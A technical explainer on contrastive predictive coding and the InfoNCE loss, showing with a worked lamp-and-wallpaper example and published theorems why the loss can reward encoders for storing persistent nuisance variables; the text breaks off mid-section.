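# Contrastive predictive coding and InfoNCE: why the loss can reward encoding nuisance variables

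## How contrastive predictive coding and the InfoNCE loss work

Contrastive predictive coding trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network receives the beginning of a signal, such as a second of speech or the top rows of a photograph, and has to pick the true continuation from a set of candidates. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced the method and its loss function, InfoNCE, which is the quantity that training minimizes. NCE stands for noise-contrastive estimation, an older statistical technique for estimating a distribution by distinguishing its samples from noise.

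The matching task serves only to train the encoder, which the user keeps afterwards. The encoder is a function that turns an observation into a vector, called its representation. As Uelwer, Robine and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, images often contain a lot of information that later tasks do not need. A good representation extracts the relevant part in fewer dimensions. The practical benefit is that later tasks need fewer labels. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder on the ImageNet photographs without labels, then adjusted it using labels for 1% of them, about 13 per class. The right class was among its top five guesses 75.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a network of the same design trained only on the labelled 1%.

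Researchers usually judge an encoder with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, train a linear predictor on its vectors using labelled examples, and measure accuracy on unseen examples. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) still describes this as a standard protocol. A linear predictor can only form weighted sums, so high accuracy means that the information is easy to read from the vector. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because it may be present in a form that a linear predictor can't read. On speech, van den Oord and colleagues raised the accuracy of recognising phones (individual speech sounds) from 64.6% to 72.5% by adding one hidden layer to the probe. A probe also tests only the variable it is trained to predict, so an encoder that does well on object classes may also encode many other variables.

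### The 2018 design

In the speech experiments by van den Oord and colleagues, an encoder with five convolutional layers reads the raw waveform and produces one vector z for every 10 milliseconds. A second network, the autoregressive model, reads these vectors in order and summarizes everything up to time t in a single context vector cₜ. This was a recurrent network with 256 outputs. For each step k into the future, a separate matrix Wₖ maps cₜ linearly to a prediction of zₜ₊ₖ. The experiments used twelve steps, or 120 milliseconds.

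The score for a candidate continuation x measures how well its vector agrees with the guess:

fₖ(xₜ₊ₖ, cₜ) = exp(zₜ₊ₖᵀ Wₖ cₜ)

The expression inside the brackets is the dot product of the candidate's vector and the predicted vector, which is large when both are long and point the same way. The exponential makes the score positive. The score is log-bilinear, meaning its logarithm is linear in z and linear in c.

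In contrastive learning, the context is called the anchor, the item a comparison starts from. The true continuation is the positive, and the other candidates are negatives. The method can also be used on data other than audio. For photographs, van den Oord and colleagues cut each image into a 7 × 7 grid of overlapping patches, summarised the rows from the top down, and predicted the vectors of up to five rows below.

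The model predicts vectors so that it doesn't have to predict the signal itself. An image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a class label with 1,024 possible values contains 10. A model that must reconstruct every pixel uses most of its capacity on information beyond the label. After training, the user discards the matrices Wₖ and keeps either z or c. The context c is better when a single vector z covers too little of the signal, as it can in speech recognition.

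### The loss and a worked case

For a set of N candidates containing one positive x⁺, the InfoNCE loss is

L = −log [ f(x⁺, c) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, c) ]

where the sum runs over all N candidates, the positive included. Training lowers the average of this quantity over many contexts and many sets of candidates. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, so the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of a classifier with N classes. With logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits.

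If four candidates have scores 8, 4, 2 and 2, and the first is the positive, the scores add up to 16. The model gives the positive a probability of 8/16, and the loss is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. If training raised the positive's score to 56 and left the others alone, the probability would be 56/64 and the loss about 0.19 bits. An encoder that mapped every input to the same vector would score all four alike, giving the positive a probability of 1/4 and a loss of 2 bits. That is the same loss as random guessing, which is why the negatives keep the encoder from settling on a constant output. Doubling all four scores doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on their ratios.

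### The optimal score

One can work out what score a perfect model would assign. Let p(x|c) be the distribution of true continuations of the context c, and p(x) the distribution from which the negatives come, here the signal at large. One candidate comes from p(x|c), the others come independently from p(x), and each position is equally likely to hold the positive. If candidate i is the positive, then the probability of the whole set is p(xᵢ|c) times the product of p(xₗ) over all the other candidates. Now divide by the product of p(xₗ) over all N candidates. That product is the same whichever candidate is the positive, so the division does not affect the comparison, and it leaves p(xᵢ|c)/p(xᵢ). Bayes' rule then gives

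P(i is the positive | candidates, c) = [ p(xᵢ|c)/p(xᵢ) ] / Σⱼ [ p(xⱼ|c)/p(xⱼ) ]

The model's probability has the same form, f(xᵢ, c)/Σⱼ f(xⱼ, c). Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so the optimal score is proportional to the density ratio p(x|c)/p(x), which is how many times more likely x is as a continuation of c than as a random sample. If silence is equally probable after every context, its ratio is 1, even if that probability is high.

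This result does not depend on the number of negatives. It also leaves the scale of the scores undetermined, as the doubling in the worked case suggests. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) note in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the optimal log-score is fixed only up to an arbitrary function of the conditioning variable, which here is the context. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023), which applies InfoNCE to agents that learn to reach goals, starts from the same fact. The derivation also assumes that the score can take any form. In practice the score is restricted to a log-bilinear form, so training finds the best approximation that the encoder and the matrices allow.

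### The link to mutual information

Averaging the logarithm of the density ratio over true pairs gives the mutual information I(x; c), which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the continuation. The loss is tied to it by an inequality:

I(x; c) ≥ log N − L

A rough argument explains the inequality. It uses the density ratio as the score in the loss, with r as the ratio's value at the positive. The ratio averages 1 over draws from p(x), so the N − 1 negatives add about N − 1 to the denominator. When N is large compared with r, the loss is about log N − log r, and its average is about log N − I. A worse score only raises the loss, so the inequality still holds. A similar argument is in the appendix of the 2018 paper and relies on an approximation. Poole and colleagues gave the first proof without the approximation.

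The loss cannot fall below zero, so the bound on mutual information, log N − L, cannot exceed log N. With four candidates, the bound is at most 2 bits, however much information the context and its continuation share. If they share 20 bits, reaching that value takes at least about a million candidates. This limits what the loss can measure but does not change the optimal score, which is the same for any N. Poole and colleagues observe that small batches can be enough to fit the score even when estimating the mutual information accurately would need large ones.

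The density ratio is a safer guide than mutual information to what the InfoNCE loss favours, and mutual information is best treated as a bound on the loss. *InfoNCE is a Variational Autoencoder* (Aitchison and Ganev, 2021) gives reasons to doubt that InfoNCE works because it maximises mutual information. With the usual restricted score, the bound generally stays loose even with unlimited negatives. Mutual information is also unchanged by any invertible scrambling of the encoder's vectors, so it cannot by itself explain why a linear probe can read them easily. The paper cites earlier work by Tschannen and colleagues, who argued that tighter estimators of mutual information gave worse representations.

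### Two views of one image

Most later work on images dropped the past and the future. In SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, an augmentation makes a random change to a photograph: it crops and resizes it, shifts its colours and blurs it. Two such draws produce two views of the same photograph, and these form the positive pair. A batch of B photographs yields 2B views, and for any anchor the 2(B − 1) views of the other photographs serve as negatives. At the default batch size of 4,096 that makes 8,190 negatives. The encoder's output passes through a small extra network, the projection head, and the loss compares the resulting vectors z:

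ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, and the sum runs over every view except the anchor. After training, the user discards the projection head, because the layer before it scores more than 10 percentage points higher under a linear probe. Chen and colleagues named this loss NT-Xent, but *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that researchers now usually call it InfoNCE as well.

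The constant τ is the temperature. It is needed partly because cosine similarity only ranges from −1 to 1. At τ = 1, the positive's exponential can exceed a negative's by a factor of at most e², about 7.4, which is too small to outweigh the sum over thousands of negatives. At τ = 0.1, the factor can reach e²⁰, nearly half a billion.

Temperature also affects how much each negative matters. Wang and Liu (2020) derived the gradient in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* and found that each negative receives a share of the total push proportional to exp(similarity/τ). In the earlier example with four candidates, the negatives have scores 4, 2 and 2. If the similarities are the logarithms of these scores, the hardest negative, the one most similar to the anchor, receives half of the push at τ = 1. Halving the temperature squares every score and raises that share to two thirds. At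 τ = 0.1 it is 99.8%. In the limit of zero temperature only the nearest negative counts, and in the limit of infinite temperature all count equally. When Wang and Liu trained an encoder with these limiting losses, it learned nothing useful at zero temperature and did clearly worse than usual at infinite temperature.

An encoder can improve at its training task while its vectors become less useful for classifying objects. When Chen and colleagues varied the temperature τ, their linear probe reached its best ImageNet accuracy, 64.4%, at τ = 0.1, where matching accuracy was 87.8%. At τ = 0.05, matching accuracy rose to 90.5% but probe accuracy fell to 59.7%. When they replaced cosine similarity with an unnormalised dot product, matching accuracy rose to about 92% and probe accuracy dropped to 57%.

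### Where the loss is in use

Losses of this family are common in 2026. Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, call InfoNCE the standard objective of contrastive learning. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) lists it as a basic ingredient of SimCLR, the image method MoCo, and CLIP, which matches photographs with captions. The paper also names as a primary application similarity search, which turns a query and every stored item into vectors and returns the items nearest to the query.

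*Giga-Embeddings* (2026) presents text models trained with InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.02. Their later training stages use groups of only eight candidates, so the ceiling log₂ N is 3 bits. *SCOUT* (2026) uses the loss to find a person in a collection of images from a written description, and reports that the most influential training setting was the number of image–caption pairs each processor handles at once. However, *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out that larger batches are likely to contain false negatives, which are items that match the anchor but that the loss treats as wrong answers. Developers filter these out. For example, *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), on searching page images of documents, keeps a hard negative only if its similarity to the query is below 95% of the positive's.

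### Slow features and nuisance variables

In their 2018 paper, van den Oord and colleagues wanted the encoder to store information that distant parts of a signal share and to discard low-level detail and local noise. Predicting only the next step would not achieve this, because a waveform hardly changes from one instant to the next and a model can exploit that smoothness. Parts of the signal that are further apart share less information, so to predict further ahead the model has to infer more global structure. They called such lasting properties "slow features" and gave as examples phonemes and intonation in speech, objects in images, and the story line of a book. Consistent with this, phone classification accuracy in their speech experiments rose from 28.5% when the model predicted two steps to 64.6% when it predicted twelve.

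They took the term from *Slow feature analysis* (Wiskott and Sejnowski, 2002), which proposed an algorithm for extracting slowly varying features from a fast-varying input. Wiskott (2014), in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Slow Feature Analysis*, gives the example of a zebra grazing in the savanna. The scene changes slowly, but receptors in an observer's eye switch between high and low activity whenever a stripe moves past. Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, a mathematical supplement to the original paper, defines the problem as finding functions of the input whose outputs y(t) have the smallest average squared rate of change, subject to zero mean, unit variance and no correlation between outputs. The first two conditions rule out a constant output, as the negatives do in InfoNCE. Wiskott assumes only that slow features extracted in a non-trivial way are likely to give a useful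 representation of the environment.

Likely is the right word, because plenty of slow things are of no use to a given task. A nuisance variable is a factor that affects the observations but is irrelevant to the task in view. Which factors count depends on the task: a speaker's voice is a nuisance for someone who wants a transcript and the whole point for someone who wants to identify the speaker. (The 2018 speech encoder stored both the voice and the words.)

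The effect of a nuisance on InfoNCE depends heavily on how long the nuisance lasts. A private nuisance is drawn afresh for each observation, like the random grain a camera sensor adds to each video frame, so the two members of a positive pair do not share it. A persistent nuisance is the same for both members of the pair but different in other sequences or images, as the speaker's voice is when the task is transcription. The hope that contrastive predictive coding will discard local noise applies only to private nuisances, because a persistent nuisance is itself a slow feature.

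A shortcut is an easy feature that solves the training task without the features wanted later. Chen and colleagues suspected that colour was a shortcut in their own method. Two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours, and a colour histogram is enough to tell one photograph from another, so a network could match crops without recognising anything in them. Feature suppression occurs when an encoder fails to represent one usable feature because another already solves the training task. It would have occurred here if the network had relied on colour and never learned shape. A shortcut does not necessarily cause suppression, since an encoder may well represent both features.

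This problem differs from spurious correlation in supervised learning. A classifier trained on photographs in which most cows stand on grass may learn to identify cows by the grass, and then fail on a cow at the beach. That error comes from a correlation between the background and the labels. InfoNCE uses no labels. Whether the representation encodes the grass depends on how the designer draws positives and negatives, and it can encode the grass even if the grass is statistically independent of every class that a user later wants to recognise.

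## What the loss counts as useful information

The claim that InfoNCE can reward an encoder for storing the grass behind a cow follows from the loss itself. It needs no assumption about neural networks, only three premises:

1. The best possible score for a candidate depends only on the density ratio p(x|c)/p(x), which is how much likelier the candidate is given the context than in general.
2. A persistent nuisance raises this ratio for the positive, which shares it with the context, and lowers it for most negatives, which come from other sequences and lack it.
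3. No term of the loss refers to a later task, so the loss treats a nuisance and a signal alike.

An encoder that stores the nuisance variable can therefore reach a lower loss than an otherwise identical encoder that discards it, unless their other features already identify the positive with certainty.

The rarer a nuisance is, the more it raises the ratio. If a background occurs in one sequence in 1,000, seeing it in the context makes a candidate with that background 1,000 times more likely. A candidate with a different background has a ratio of zero.

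All this assumes that the negatives come from other sequences. Gulati and Nemenman (2026) argue in *Contrast encodes inductive bias* that the choice of negatives decides which information the loss measures. A nuisance that differs between the positive and the negatives becomes a shortcut, while storing one they share brings no gain. When the negatives come from the same moment of other sequences, any feature that varies between sequences can lower the loss, including a background that stays constant within each sequence. When they come from the same sequence, encoding that background no longer helps, because only the predictive information that remains once the sequence is known can lower the loss.

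The premise about later tasks follows almost directly from the loss, which contains only the scores of positives and negatives. Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations*, proved a sharper version for a method that treats each image as its own class. Without augmentation, shuffling the encoder's vectors among the images leaves the loss unchanged, so an encoder that groups the cats together does no better than one that scatters them among the dogs. Augmentation removes some of this freedom, because when two photographs can yield the same view, their vectors have to be close. But two crops can look alike because of similar grass as well as similar cows. The network's architecture and the training procedure also favour some arrangements over others, and Wu and colleagues found that encoders trained without augmentation were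 much worse but not useless.

Designers of related training tasks have had to remove unwanted cues by hand. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) list several in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*. Networks that had to work out the relative position of two image patches could use chromatic aberration, the colour fringes that a camera lens produces, so designers converted the patches to grey. Designers also stabilised films to remove camera motion. The paper also lists scenes dominated by one agent or object, but gives no fix for them.

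For InfoNCE, a stored feature is useful to the extent that it helps identify which candidate in the list is the positive. If the model uses only what the encoder has stored about the context and the candidates, its lowest possible loss is the remaining uncertainty, in bits, about which candidate is the positive. An additional feature can't increase this uncertainty, because the model can score the candidates without using it. The feature lowers the minimum loss by exactly the amount it reduces the uncertainty.

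### A lamp and a wallpaper

Suppose each sequence is a short video of a lamp in a room. The lamp is on or off with equal probability, and it keeps its state from the context to the target with probability 0.9. The wallpaper has one of 1,024 equally common patterns, independent of the lamp, and stays the same throughout the sequence. The user wants to know whether the lamp is on, so the lamp is the signal and the wallpaper is a persistent nuisance. Each set of 256 candidates contains the true target and 255 negatives from other sequences.

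Through the wallpaper, the context and the target share log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Through the lamp they share 0.53 bits, which is one bit minus the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about a state that flips one time in ten. The lowest average loss for each kind of encoder is:

| What the encoder stores | Loss (bits) | Improvement on chance (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.00 | 0 |
| Lamp only | 7.47 | 0.53 |
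| Wallpaper only | 0.24 | 7.76 |
| Lamp and wallpaper | 0.18 | 7.82 |

These figures follow from the density ratios. For an encoder of the lamp alone, a candidate whose lamp agrees with the context has a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and one whose lamp disagrees has a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The ratios of the 255 negatives add up to about 255. If the target's lamp agrees with the context, the loss is log₂(1 + 255/1.8), or about 7.16 bits. If the lamp has flipped, the loss is log₂(1 + 255/0.2), or about 10.32 bits. Weighting these losses by 0.9 and 0.1 gives an expected loss of 7.47 bits.

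If the encoder captures only the wallpaper, the ratio is 1,024 when the patterns match and zero when they don't, so the only negatives it can't distinguish from the positive are those with the same wallpaper. Each negative matches with probability 1/1,024. In 78% of sets, no negative matches and the loss is zero. In 19%, exactly one matches, so the positive gets probability 1/2 and the loss is 1 bit. The few sets with more matches bring the average loss to 0.24 bits.

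An encoder that stores both can use the lamp to break ties, but this only helps in the 22% of sets that have a rival. With one rival, using the lamp lowers the average loss from 1 bit to 0.73. Averaged over all sets, the loss falls from 0.24 bits to 0.18.

So the lamp is worth 0.53 bits to an encoder that stores nothing else, but about 0.06 bits, almost 90% less, to one that already stores the wallpaper. The wallpaper is worth 7.76 bits on its own and still about 7.3 bits to an encoder that already stores the lamp.

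The size of the drop depends on the number of candidates. With 16 candidates, a negative rarely shares the positive's wallpaper, so the lamp adds only about 0.004 bits to what the wallpaper provides. With 16,384 candidates, about 16 negatives share the positive's wallpaper, and the lamp adds about 0.50 bits, close to its full value. Larger sets restore the reward for encoding the signal, but they don't reduce the reward for encoding the nuisance. At 16,384 candidates, the wallpaper alone improves on chance by nearly 10 bits, because the ceiling of log₂ N has risen to 14.

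The lamp's additional value also depends on the number of wallpapers. If there were about a million instead of 1,024, a set of 256 would almost never contain a negative with the same wallpaper as the positive, and the lamp would add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. If every sequence had its own wallpaper, the lamp would add nothing.

### Storing a nuisance and losing the signal

Three claims are easy to run together here:

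- The loss rewards the encoder for storing the nuisance.
- Once the encoder stores the nuisance, the reward for the signal shrinks, though as long as some negatives share the nuisance it does not vanish.
- The encoder loses the signal.

Encoding nuisance variables does not by itself make the encoder discard the useful signal. In the lamp example, the encoder with the lowest loss stores both variables, and a user could train a probe on its output to recover the lamp. The 2018 speech encoder is a real example, since it stored the voice as well as the words. The encoder would drop the lamp only if something besides the loss favoured the wallpaper.

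Limited capacity can make training favour dropping the lamp. Suppose the encoder can output only 1,024 different vectors. If it uses one for each wallpaper, it reaches a loss of 0.24 bits and stores nothing about the lamp. To store the lamp state too, it could group the wallpapers into 512 pairs and give each pair two vectors, one for each lamp state. More negatives would then look like the positive, and the loss would be 0.34 bits. With 2,048 vectors, the encoder could store both the wallpaper and the lamp state.

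Ending training early can also keep the encoder from learning the lamp, even though the best encoder would include it. The gradient of the loss with respect to each candidate's log-score is the probability the model gives that candidate minus the correct probability, which is 1 for the positive and 0 for the others. Once the encoder has learned the wallpaper, the positive's probability is near 1 in most sets, so those sets hardly change the encoder any more. The remaining gradient for learning the lamp comes from the 22% of sets with a rival.

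Some features are also easier to learn than others. A model with a lower loss can represent simple features better and other features worse (*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, 2021).

In an early version of this argument, Ozair and colleagues said that a powerful network can optimise the objective by exaggerating one small difference between unpaired samples, so it doesn't have to learn any others. This overstates what the loss allows, because a network that encodes only the wallpaper can still gain 0.24 bits by learning more. The argument is more accurate when the shared information far exceeds what the training data can test. Ozair and colleagues trained contrastive predictive coding on 50,000 pairs of images of handwritten characters, in which each character in the second image was the next letter of its alphabet. A linear probe could identify the characters almost perfectly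 when each image had one or two, but its accuracy fell sharply at three, where the possible combinations (137,280) outnumbered the training pairs.

The form of the score can affect which factors an encoder captures, even if its capacity is sufficient for all of them. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, generated data from ten hidden factors and trained an encoder with ten outputs. Within each positive pair, five of the factors changed less than the other five. With the standard loss, a linear map from the encoder's outputs recovered the more persistent factors but explained almost none of the variance in the less persistent ones (R² ≈ 0). Rusak and colleagues then gave the score a trainable weight for each dimension, so that it could tolerate larger changes in some factors than in others. The encoder then recovered both groups, learning the more persistent factors first.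 Since the available information and the number of outputs were the same in both cases, the standard score's rigidity caused the encoder to lose the less persistent factors.

This matters for the lamp, which is less persistent than the wallpaper. But recovering more factors does not always help. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the more flexible score raised average accuracy at identifying which augmentations had been applied from 57.7% to 80.5%, where chance is 50%, while accuracy on object classes fell from 90.9% to 88.4%. For classifying objects, the less persistent factors were mostly nuisance variables.

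### Why a private nuisance brings no reward

Now suppose that each frame also has camera grain, one of 1,024 patterns drawn independently for each frame. The grain carries as many bits as the wallpaper, but it doesn't help to identify the positive, because the target's grain and any negative's grain each match the context's grain once in 1,024 cases. Knowing the context doesn't make any grain pattern more likely, so the grain contributes a factor of 1 to the density ratio. An encoder that stored only the grain would have a loss of 8 bits, the same as guessing.

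Experiments are consistent with this. When Gulati and Nemenman drew new noise for every frame, contrastive training produced representations about as good as those of an encoder trained with labels.

Whether the loss favors discarding the grain depends on the score. In the log-bilinear score of van den Oord and colleagues, the matrix W can give zero weight to the directions that hold the grain, so storing it there doesn't increase the loss. Cosine similarity has no such matrix and compares whole vectors, so independent grain in the two vectors of a true pair would usually make them less similar. The loss then favors removing the grain, at least from the vectors being compared.

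The loss also doesn't reward storing a variable the user wants if that variable changes independently between the two members of a pair. In *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning*, Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen (2024) call whatever a pair shares its content and whatever differs within the pair its style. A background that appears in both views is therefore content, even if the user doesn't care about it. Bizeul and colleagues predict that contrastive methods lose style, and they tested this by training decoders to reconstruct images from frozen representations. The reconstructions from SimCLR's vectors had lost much of the original orientation and colour, which the augmentations had altered.

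### Does mutual information explain what these methods learn?

The lamp example counts information in bits, which may suggest that contrastive learning works because it maximises the mutual information between views. This explanation draws on Ralph Linsker's 1988 InfoMax principle, which is to choose the representation that has the most mutual information with the input. Wu and colleagues defend a version of this explanation. They show that several contrastive methods for images maximise a lower bound on the mutual information between views, and use this to compare and simplify the methods. If the explanation is wrong, the argument about nuisances may seem wrong too.

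The most direct evidence against the explanation comes from *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019). They cut images of handwritten digits in half and used the top and bottom halves as a positive pair. Their encoders were invertible, so the input could be recovered exactly from the output. Invertible encoders don't change the mutual information, so if mutual information were all that mattered, training would have had nothing to improve. Yet the InfoNCE estimate rose during training, and so did the accuracy of a linear probe for the digit, which exceeded the roughly 85% that a linear classifier reaches on the raw pixels.

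They then trained an encoder of the same design to make the linear classifier's task as hard as possible. The classifier's accuracy fell well below 85%, although this encoder also preserved all the information. In a thought experiment, they make the same point with lossless file compression. A PNG file contains everything in the image, but a linear classifier reading its raw bits would probably do badly.

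Tschannen and colleagues compared a simple bilinear score with a more flexible neural network that took both vectors as input. Under a second estimator, the network gave a tighter bound on mutual information, but its representations barely beat raw pixels, while those from the bilinear score clearly did. They also trained a convolutional encoder and a fully connected one to reach the same value of the bound. The convolutional encoder gave clearly better representations, even though both reached about 94% accuracy when trained with labels.

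The argument about nuisances doesn't imply that an encoder will keep all of a nuisance. Tschannen and colleagues added the same random noise to both halves of each image, which makes the noise a persistent nuisance, and trained an encoder that was free to discard information. The encoder started out close to a plain copy of its input and became harder and harder to invert during training, which suggests that it was suppressing part of the noise, though they didn't measure how much of the noise a probe could still read. This result is consistent with the argument. The batches had 128 items, so nothing the encoder kept could lower the loss more than 7 bits below chance level, and noise made up of 392 independent numbers contains far more information than an encoder needs to tell 128 items apart.

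In *InfoNCE Is Variational Inference in a Recognition Parameterised Model* (2024), the published version of their 2021 paper, Aitchison and Ganev instead interpret InfoNCE as fitting a latent-variable model. Such a model explains observations through hidden variables, and its prior specifies how those variables are distributed, for instance how the hidden variables of a context relate to those of its continuation. One usually fits the model by maximising the ELBO, a lower bound on the log-probability it assigns to the data. This normally requires a decoder that reconstructs the observations. Aitchison and Ganev define their model through the encoder so that the reconstruction term drops out, and they show that InfoNCE is equivalent to the model's ELBO. This ELBO equals the mutual information, up to a constant, only when the optimal prior is also learned.

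Bizeul and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different model. They find that contrastive losses replace the reconstruction term with the entropy of the representations, and that this substitution creates the apparent link to mutual information. In their account, the substitution causes representations to lose style information and does not help representation learning.

The argument about nuisances holds even if mutual information doesn't explain the quality of a representation, because its premises concern the optimal score and what enters the loss. The latent-variable interpretations don't remove the incentive to encode nuisances either, since a prior under which the vectors of a pair lie close together suits a static background at least as well as a moving object.

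The criticism needs correcting because the score functions used in practice are restricted, so encoding a feature lowers the loss only if the feature is in a form the score function can use. An invertible encoder preserves all the information about the wallpaper even before training, but training can still lower the loss by rearranging the vectors until their dot products distinguish matching wallpapers from different ones. The same pressure probably makes a persistent nuisance easy to read with a linear probe, as it did for the digits.

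The loss can be read as an amount of mutual information only if the negatives are also independent. Tschannen and colleagues showed that if the items in a batch share a component, the InfoNCE estimate can exceed the true mutual information. The lamp example draws its negatives independently, so its figures in bits are still the correct values of the loss. However, these figures don't predict probe accuracy. A feature that contributes 7.76 bits is not necessarily easier to decode than one that contributes 0.06, and two encoders with the same loss can differ widely in what can be decoded from them with a probe.

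## What has been proved about optimal encoders

Several theorems describe the encoders that minimise the contrastive loss. Most assume unlimited negatives and an encoder that can compute any function. Some show that an optimal encoder may store only the background, a nuisance variable, while others show that optimal encoders recover the signal. Whether the nuisance is the same in both members of a positive pair explains much of this apparent conflict.

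### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, analysed InfoNCE for encoders whose vectors all have length 1, so that every input lands on the surface of a sphere. Write u for the anchor's vector, v for the positive's, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the vectors of M negatives. The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, so the loss splits in two:

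L = −u·v/τ + log [ exp(u·v/τ) + Σᵢ exp(u·wᵢ/τ) ]

When M is large, the positive's own entry in the sum hardly matters, and the sum is about M times its average. Averaging over many pairs and subtracting log M, which is the loss from guessing, leaves

−(1/τ) E[u·v] + E_u [ log E_w exp(u·w/τ) ]

The error of this approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M. The term with v is lowest when both inputs in every positive pair have identical vectors, a property called alignment. The term with w is lowest when the vectors of random inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, a property called uniformity. The definitions of alignment and uniformity do not specify what the inputs show.

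Wang and Isola plotted encoders of small photographs in a setting where the output vectors lie on a circle and the temperature is 0.5. In this setting, an encoder with a constant output is perfectly aligned, but the two terms of its loss are −2 and 2, so it does no better than guessing. For an encoder that is both aligned and uniform, the terms are −2 and 0.82, which puts its loss 1.18 nats (1.70 bits) below chance. No encoder on the circle can achieve a lower loss at that temperature, regardless of how much information its vectors contain about the input.

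In the lamp example, the score could take any form, and an extra feature could help break ties. Here the score is a fixed function of the angle between two vectors, and an encoder that is already aligned and uniform gains nothing by storing another feature.

Such an encoder does not always exist. If the data vary in fewer dimensions than the sphere has, an encoder may be unable to spread them over it. With a finite set of photographs, alignment maps all views of each photograph to a single point, and finitely many points can't cover a sphere. Training can at best approach the limit the theorem describes.

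Wang and Isola expected alignment to make an encoder mostly invariant to unneeded noise. This holds for private nuisances but not for persistent ones.

### An encoder that copies the background

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) gives an explicit example. The data are videos of a dot moving over random background noise that stays the same throughout each video but differs between videos. The model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the representation of the next frame instead of the frame itself. In the InfoNCE version, the positive pair is the predicted vector and the encoder's vector for the same frame.

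Suppose the encoder copies the values of some background pixels into its vector and ignores the dot. The pixels don't change, so a predictor that returns its input unchanged is exactly right, and alignment is perfect. Across videos, the pixel values are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The distribution of such vectors is the same in every direction, so scaling each one to length 1 spreads them evenly over the sphere. The encoder is therefore aligned and uniform, and it minimizes the loss with no information about the dot.

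Removing the negatives doesn't help by itself. The same encoder also minimises the loss of VICReg, which penalises prediction errors, outputs that vary too little across a batch, and correlations between outputs. It avoids all three penalties because the noise it copies is perfectly predictable, varies enough if it is strong enough, and has uncorrelated pixels.

The paper makes the stronger claim that the representation will contain only the noise when the slowest features belong to a fixed background. The construction doesn't prove this, because other encoders might reach the same minimum. There is still reason to expect noise to have an advantage. A dot has two coordinates, so a smooth encoder of the dot alone can't fill a sphere of more than two dimensions. Practical encoders have hundreds of outputs, and an encoder of hundreds of independent noise pixels can fill a sphere of that size.

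### Suppressing a feature at the minimum

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* generalizes the argument. It models each observation as generated from several independent features, such as colour and shape, and assumes that the observation determines all of them. An encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its output vectors is the same for every value of that feature, in which case no probe can recover the feature from the vectors. An encoder distinguishes a feature if different values of that feature never produce the same vector.

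Proposition 1 of the paper states that, for any feature, the minimum of the loss with unlimited negatives is within reach of an encoder that suppresses the feature and also of an encoder that distinguishes it. The proof assumes that:

- each feature is uniformly distributed on a sphere with the same dimension as the encoder's output;
- augmentation never makes views of two different originals coincide;
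- the encoder can be any function, apart from mathematical pathologies.

An encoder that outputs only the value of one feature, such as colour, is optimal. It is aligned because both views of an image share the same colour, and its vectors are uniform on the sphere because the colours are. Since the features are independent, these vectors contain no information about shape. An encoder that outputs only shape is optimal for the same reason.

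These assumptions make all features equally good, since each one fills the sphere by itself. Proposition 1 therefore shows that the loss can be equally low whether the encoder keeps a nuisance or a signal, not that it is lower for the nuisance. Using more negatives or optimising more thoroughly thus need not recover a suppressed feature. The lamp example is similar when every sequence has its own wallpaper and the lamp adds nothing.

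Proposition 2 concerns features shared by the positive and all the negatives. Suppose that every image in a comparison has the same colour, though the colour may change from one comparison to the next. Then every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses colour. Among images of one colour, say red, the loss is an ordinary InfoNCE loss on the remaining features, and it is minimised only when the encoder's vectors are uniformly distributed on the sphere. The same is true of blue. Since an encoder can map red and blue images differently, it can meet both requirements at once, so every minimiser must meet both. Its vectors therefore have the same distribution for red and blue images, which is the definition of suppression.

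This result is stronger than the earlier point that storing a constant background does not lower the loss when all candidates come from the same video. When the vectors lie on a sphere, storing the background raises the loss, because an encoder that reserves part of the sphere for each background spreads each video's frames less evenly.

Proposition 2 also applies to useful features. If all candidates come from one recording, the optimal encoder discards the speaker's voice, even if the user wants to identify speakers. Training on hard negatives involves a weaker version of this trade-off. Hard negatives resemble the anchor in features the encoder already uses, so they push it towards other features. The paper argues that a strong focus on hard negatives leads the encoder to suppress the features it used before.

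### Which tasks survive when features are partly stable

The two propositions divide features into those a pair shares and those it doesn't. Many real features are in between, like the lamp, which keeps its state nine times in ten. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) ranks features by how stable they are across two views.

They define an operator T, which takes a function f of one view and returns its expected value given the other view:

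(Tf)(x) = E[ f(X₂) | X₁ = x ]

For certain functions, called modes, this prediction is a scaled copy of the function itself, so that Tf = λf. The eigenvalue λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how stable the function is between the two views. It is 1 if the function always has the same value in both views, and 0 if one view gives no help in predicting the function's value in the other.

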